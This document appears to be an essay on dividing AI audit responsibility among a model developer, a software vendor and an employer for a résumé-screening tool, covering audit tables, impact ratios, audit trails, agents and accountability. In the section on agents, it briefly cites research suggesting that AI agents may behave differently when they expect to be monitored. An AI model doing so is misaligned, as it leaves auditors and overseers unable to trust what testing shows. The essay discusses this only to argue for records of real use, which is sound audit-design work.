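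For the recruitment tool, the governance auditor might tell the model auditor which risks the developer had accepted and who had approved them. The model auditor could then check whether those risks were as small as the developer believed, and give the vendor's application auditor a list of known weaknesses, such as poor results on résumés in certain languages. The application auditor would test for these in the finished tool. If women's scores fell after a model update, the application auditor should report this to the other two auditors. The model auditor could look for the cause, and the governance auditor could check whether the developer had a working procedure for handling customer complaints.

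This plan is better than three unconnected audits, but Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should conduct the audits and how to make sure that anyone acts on them. A vendor's auditor may know what information to ask for but have no right to receive it. The plan also has no separate layer for the deployer. The application audit would have to cover an employer's cut-off score and its recruiters' habits, but the vendor will often arrange that audit without seeing either.

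### Control, knowledge and independence

The work could be assigned by control, so that whoever can change a part of the system has to show that it works. The developer would answer for the model, the vendor for its instructions and the employer for its cut-off. Findings would then reach somebody who could act on them. But each company would be auditing its own work, and nobody would answer for a fault that arises between two parts that work well separately, as with the hospital's ward alarm.

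Assigning audit work according to what each organisation knows would do more to get developers to disclose lists of failures, but a company could then reduce its duties by learning less. Reed and colleagues describe this incentive in existing regulation, where a firm that barely monitors its AI can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors it carefully produces evidence that can be used against it. Companies required to disclose the failures they know about should therefore also be required to look for them.

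Audit results are more believable when the auditor is independent, but outside auditors often lack access and can't fix the problems they find. They are also scarce and expensive, so having them confirm every routine setting would be a waste.

Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. This is a fair way to apportion blame afterwards, but it is harder to use in advance because the four criteria can point to four different companies. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many regulated firms, funded the research, though the views are the researchers' own.

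Much of the conflict disappears if organisations can share a check. The company that knows about a part of the system can supply the evidence, the company that controls that part can correct and re-test it, and an independent auditor can sign the conclusion. Whoever can run the test on the real system should do so, unless a bad result would lead to a lost sale or a lawsuit for them. In that case, an outsider should run the test, or at least repeat a sample of it.

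### The division applied to the recruitment tool

On this basis, the main checks on the recruitment tool might be divided as follows. The lead auditor is an outside firm responsible for the conclusion about the whole process.

| Check | Who supplies the evidence | Who tests | Who signs | Who re-tests after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its release rules and listed the model's known failures | Developer | Developer's internal auditors; an outsider repeats a sample | Developer's outside auditor | Developer, at every release |
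| Résumés stay confidential and get deleted on time | Developer and vendor, each for its own servers | Each company's security auditor | The same auditors | Each company, when it changes its servers or hosts |
| Matched résumés get similar scores | Vendor; developer for the model version | Outside tester, on the product as sold | Outside tester | Vendor, before it accepts a new model or changes its instructions |
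| The score suits the job | Employer, on the job; vendor, on the jobs it has tested | Vendor for jobs on its list; employer, with outside help, for others | Lead auditor | Employer, before it uses the tool for a new kind of job |
| The cut-off does not exclude one group disproportionately | Employer, from applicant records | Lead auditor | Lead auditor | Employer, when it moves the cut-off |
| Recruiters use their own judgement | Employer, from scores and decisions | Lead auditor | Lead auditor | Employer, when it changes its procedures |
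| The whole process treats matched applicants alike | Developer, vendor and employer | Lead auditor | Lead auditor | Lead auditor, after any change above an agreed limit |

The whole process needs its own test because small disparities multiply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The tool passes 400 of the men and 360 of the women to the recruiters, which is an impact ratio of 0.90. The recruiters invite 50% of those men and 44% of those women, a ratio of 0.88. In total, 200 men and about 158 women get an interview:

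0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 0.79

One auditor could correctly report that the tool's ratio was above four-fifths, and another could report the same for the recruiters, even though the ratio for the whole process was below four-fifths. Neither the vendor nor the employer would notice this from its own figures.

If the developer releases a new model and it passes the vendor's re-test, the vendor tells its customers the date of the switch. The employer still needs to check its cut-off score, because a new model can treat men and women alike but score everyone five points higher, so that a cut-off of 70 admits far more people. The vendor has a commercial reason to pass the new model, so the outside tester should later repeat some of the vendor's re-tests.

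Deciding who appoints the lead auditor is the most awkward part. The employer uses the tool and will probably face any discrimination claim, but the vendor has contracts with both its suppliers and the employers, and can spread the cost. It seems best for the vendor to arrange the audit, but to have to choose from firms that a regulator has assessed, as medical device manufacturers do under the five-country programme. Employers would see the full results for the settings they use.

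Kim and colleagues use a similar matrix in their framework for outside assurance. Their matrix covers the roles around one system, from an organisation's leaders to the people affected, at every stage from deciding the system's purpose to monitoring it in use. An assessor can give one of four overall grades, including "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The lead auditor should be free to give that grade too. Otherwise an auditor who can't get the employer's interview records may narrow the question without saying so and report a pass on whatever is left.

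### Terms of collaboration

The table will not work unless the organisations commit themselves beforehand to certain things:

- They agree on criteria before anyone tests, including which groups to compare, how many cases to use and how large a gap counts as a failure.
- The developer and vendor give testers an interface to the same version and settings that customers use, and do not train on the test cases.
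- Each company gives notice of changes that could affect the next one, with time to compare the old and new versions. Urgent security repairs can go ahead with notice afterwards.
- All of them keep version records that an auditor can match, so that a score from 3 March leads to a particular model, set of instructions and cut-off.
- Incident reports travel in both directions. The employer reports strange scores to the vendor, and the developer warns every affected vendor about a fault that one customer has found.
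- One named auditor leads the audit of the whole system and can put questions to each company directly.
- Small deployers get help with the cost.

Notice needs to cover the end of a service as well as updates to it. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could respond only through an online form. An employer whose vendor lost its model overnight might screen applicants with a hurriedly chosen, untested replacement.

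Few vendors, and even fewer employers, could negotiate all this with a large developer. UK financial regulation offers a way round this. According to Reed and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority requires a firm that outsources important work to ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Although the rule binds the financial firm, suppliers that wanted banks as customers began to offer suitable contracts, because no bank could lawfully sign without them. A similar rule could bar employers from using a hiring tool unless its vendor has accepted certain terms, and it might have the same effect if it covered enough employers. Developers may resist more than ordinary suppliers did, since they find it hard to promise how a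 model will behave.

Incident reporting gives companies another reason to avoid looking for faults, because a company that reports a fault admits that it knew about it. Regulators can weaken this incentive without granting immunity. The UK's data protection regulator already tells firms that it will take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond to a breach. A regulator could also treat companies that fail to look for faults more harshly than those that find faults and report them promptly.

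The cost of testing looks manageable for small deployers if they share it. Testing Singapore's résumé-scoring tool took the vendor and tester about 220 hours between them. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $33,000, which is too much for a firm that hires ten people a year but would be $165 each if 200 customers shared it. The shared test would have to cover the settings these customers use, and each customer would still need a brief check of its own cut-off and of what its recruiters do. For a very small employer, that check would have little statistical value, so it might be better for the vendor to lock the settings to ones it had tested.

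### Shared records of what changed

Matching versions across three companies is difficult when the records sit in emails, configuration files and engineers' memories. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that each organisation keep a chronological record of events in an AI system's life. The record would cover human decisions as well as technical events such as training runs, tests and changes to instructions. A manager who approved a release or waived a safety requirement for a month would have to enter a name, a reason and the scope of the decision.

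They illustrate the need for an audit trail with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators want to know which model was running, which instructions it had, and whether anybody had authorised a hurried fix. An audit trail would let them look this up instead of reconstructing it from whatever records people had kept.

The trail makes later tampering detectable by means of a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data does. Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

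new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

If someone altered an entry from March, its hash would no longer fit the April entries. But an organisation that controlled the entire record could recalculate all the later hashes, so for an audit it would be wise to deposit copies of the hashes with an outsider. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several companies.

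Companies can link their audit records without opening them to one another. A developer could publish a signed pointer, which identifies an entry in its private record and gives a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of a test report. The vendor would copy the pointer into its own trail, and the employer would copy the vendor's. The lead auditor could then confirm that all three were referring to the same version and, if later shown the report, that nobody had changed it since the hash was published. This would answer part of the trade-secret objection to disclosure under the EU's AI Act.

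But a signature only proves who made a statement, and the statement may still be false. A vendor that reaches a model over the internet can't inspect it, so it has to trust the developer that the version label matches what is running. A hash can't show that someone never recorded an event. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that the trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If women's scores fell two days after a model update, an auditor could use the trail to identify the update as a possible cause, but somebody would still have to run both versions to find out whether it was responsible.

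The researchers have written a small open-source program that records training, tests, use and approvals, and report that it needs few changes to existing software. They have not yet studied whether auditors can work with these records or whether keeping them changes how companies behave. They also warn about privacy and about using logs to watch staff. For the recruitment tool, the audit trail should hold references to résumés and scores, and the employer should keep the originals under stricter access rules.

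### When an AI agent assembles the chain

All of this assumes that somebody can list the organisations in the chain before the audit starts, which AI agents make difficult. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, and as Reed and colleagues explain, it can bring in other AIs and outside tools. If an employer asks an agent to find five good candidates for a warehouse job, the agent might use a skills-test website and a translation service on Monday, and on Tuesday a background-check company that neither the vendor nor the employer has ever dealt with.

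Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's boundaries can be defined when it goes into use and the companies behind it can be given clear roles. They recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Those were 2025 models, and today's would probably do better, but the difference between the two offices is still a good reason to test an agent with the people who will use it.

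Testing every possible chain is impractical when an agent has many tools. If it can choose among 20 tools and make three calls in a row, there are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, possible sequences, and running 500 pairs of matched résumés through each would take four million pairs. With four approved tools there are 64 sequences and 32,000 pairs, which a computer could process. The division of work can therefore still work if the employer or vendor limits the agent to a list of approved tools, each from a company that has accepted the terms on access, notice and incidents. Reed and colleagues similarly argue on legal grounds that firms need technical limits on what an agent may do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

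Such a list takes away some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. A vendor could limit this loss by letting the agent use unapproved tools for harmless tasks, such as looking up a postcode, and blocking them for anything that affects who gets the job. The company that sets the permissions should also supply the evidence about them, since nobody else knows what they were. Software could check every call in the audit trail against the list, so the auditor would not have to sample. Records of real work are particularly valuable because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, recent research suggests that agents may behave differently when they expect to be monitored.

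Re-testing is harder to fit in. A yearly audit, or even one for each new model, will miss changes that a tool's owner makes between audits. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, want AI assurance to follow cybersecurity, where firms moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their safeguards. Their framework turns evidence from many sources into pass or fail results and combines them into a continuously updated verdict on a system or a whole organisation. They compared 13 existing audit frameworks and concluded that these relied too much on documents and one-off reviews. Their own framework reached the "posture-ready" level, but on a benchmark they had designed. Continuous monitoring would help considerably with agents, but it can repeatedly report "pass" on a measure that misses the fault, so people still have to review what it measures.

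The law on who is responsible for a general-purpose agent is becoming a little clearer. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same documents show that the use is feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertised its agent as good at selecting staff would therefore be unlikely to avoid a provider's duties by excluding that use in its terms. The guidelines don't settle what duties the background-check company has when an agent uses its service without notice.

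Even a perfect audit of one chain would miss a risk that Reed and colleagues raise for finance. Agents built on similar models may all make the same decisions without any contact between their owners. In hiring, 50 employers could reject the same applicant because of a single quirk in a model they share. No employer could detect this from its own records, so a regulator would have to collect and compare results across employers.

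### Whether audits lead to accountability

A more basic objection is that even well-designed audits often change nothing. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* and found that only some audits led to the accountability they were meant to produce. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms.

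Audit tools show a similar imbalance. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found plenty of tools for evaluating AI systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change afterwards. They cite a survey from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), in which only 7% of 152 practitioners used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

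*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) also repeats the warning of Birhane and colleagues that audits can reinforce existing imbalances of power and lend themselves to audit washing. Dividing an audit among several firms could make this worse. The recruitment tool's table has seven checks and several signatures, all of which a vendor could use in its advertising. If an applicant then proved discrimination, each signatory might truthfully reply that its own part was in order. This is the main reason to make one auditor sign for the whole process and accept liability for careless work.

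Some of the audits the sceptics reviewed did lead to sanctions and changes, so their evidence is less bleak than the broken bus metaphor suggests. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of the UK data protection regulator's 2023 fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. The regulator could both gather the evidence and impose the penalty, which a firm working for a fee can seldom do. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues add that early studies of facial recognition and criminal risk scores, by journalists, academics and campaigners, sometimes led companies to change their products. Those outsiders had no formal powers, but they had publicity and people willing to campaign on the results. These examples suggest that an audit needs either a regulator behind it or an audience that can put pressure on the company. New York's law, despite its faults, was at least meant to provide such an audience.

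Kim and colleagues respond by changing what an audit involves. Their assessors examine a model's outputs, interview the people who commissioned, built and used the system, and recommend specific improvements. They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their views. The results were encouraging but preliminary. The company had already retired its tool, the housing system was still in testing, and nobody has yet followed an organisation long enough to learn whether the recommendations improved its AI. In both trials, the assessors did not interview the people the system affected, although the framework gives them a role.

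Applicants are also missing from the recruitment tool's table, though they are the most likely to notice certain faults, such as a tool that rejects everyone with a foreign degree. They could have a way to complain to the lead auditor as well as to the employer, and the auditor could publish the faults it found and who was supposed to fix them. Researchers could then see how many faults the companies had corrected, and how quickly, which would be better evidence of accountability than the number of audits.
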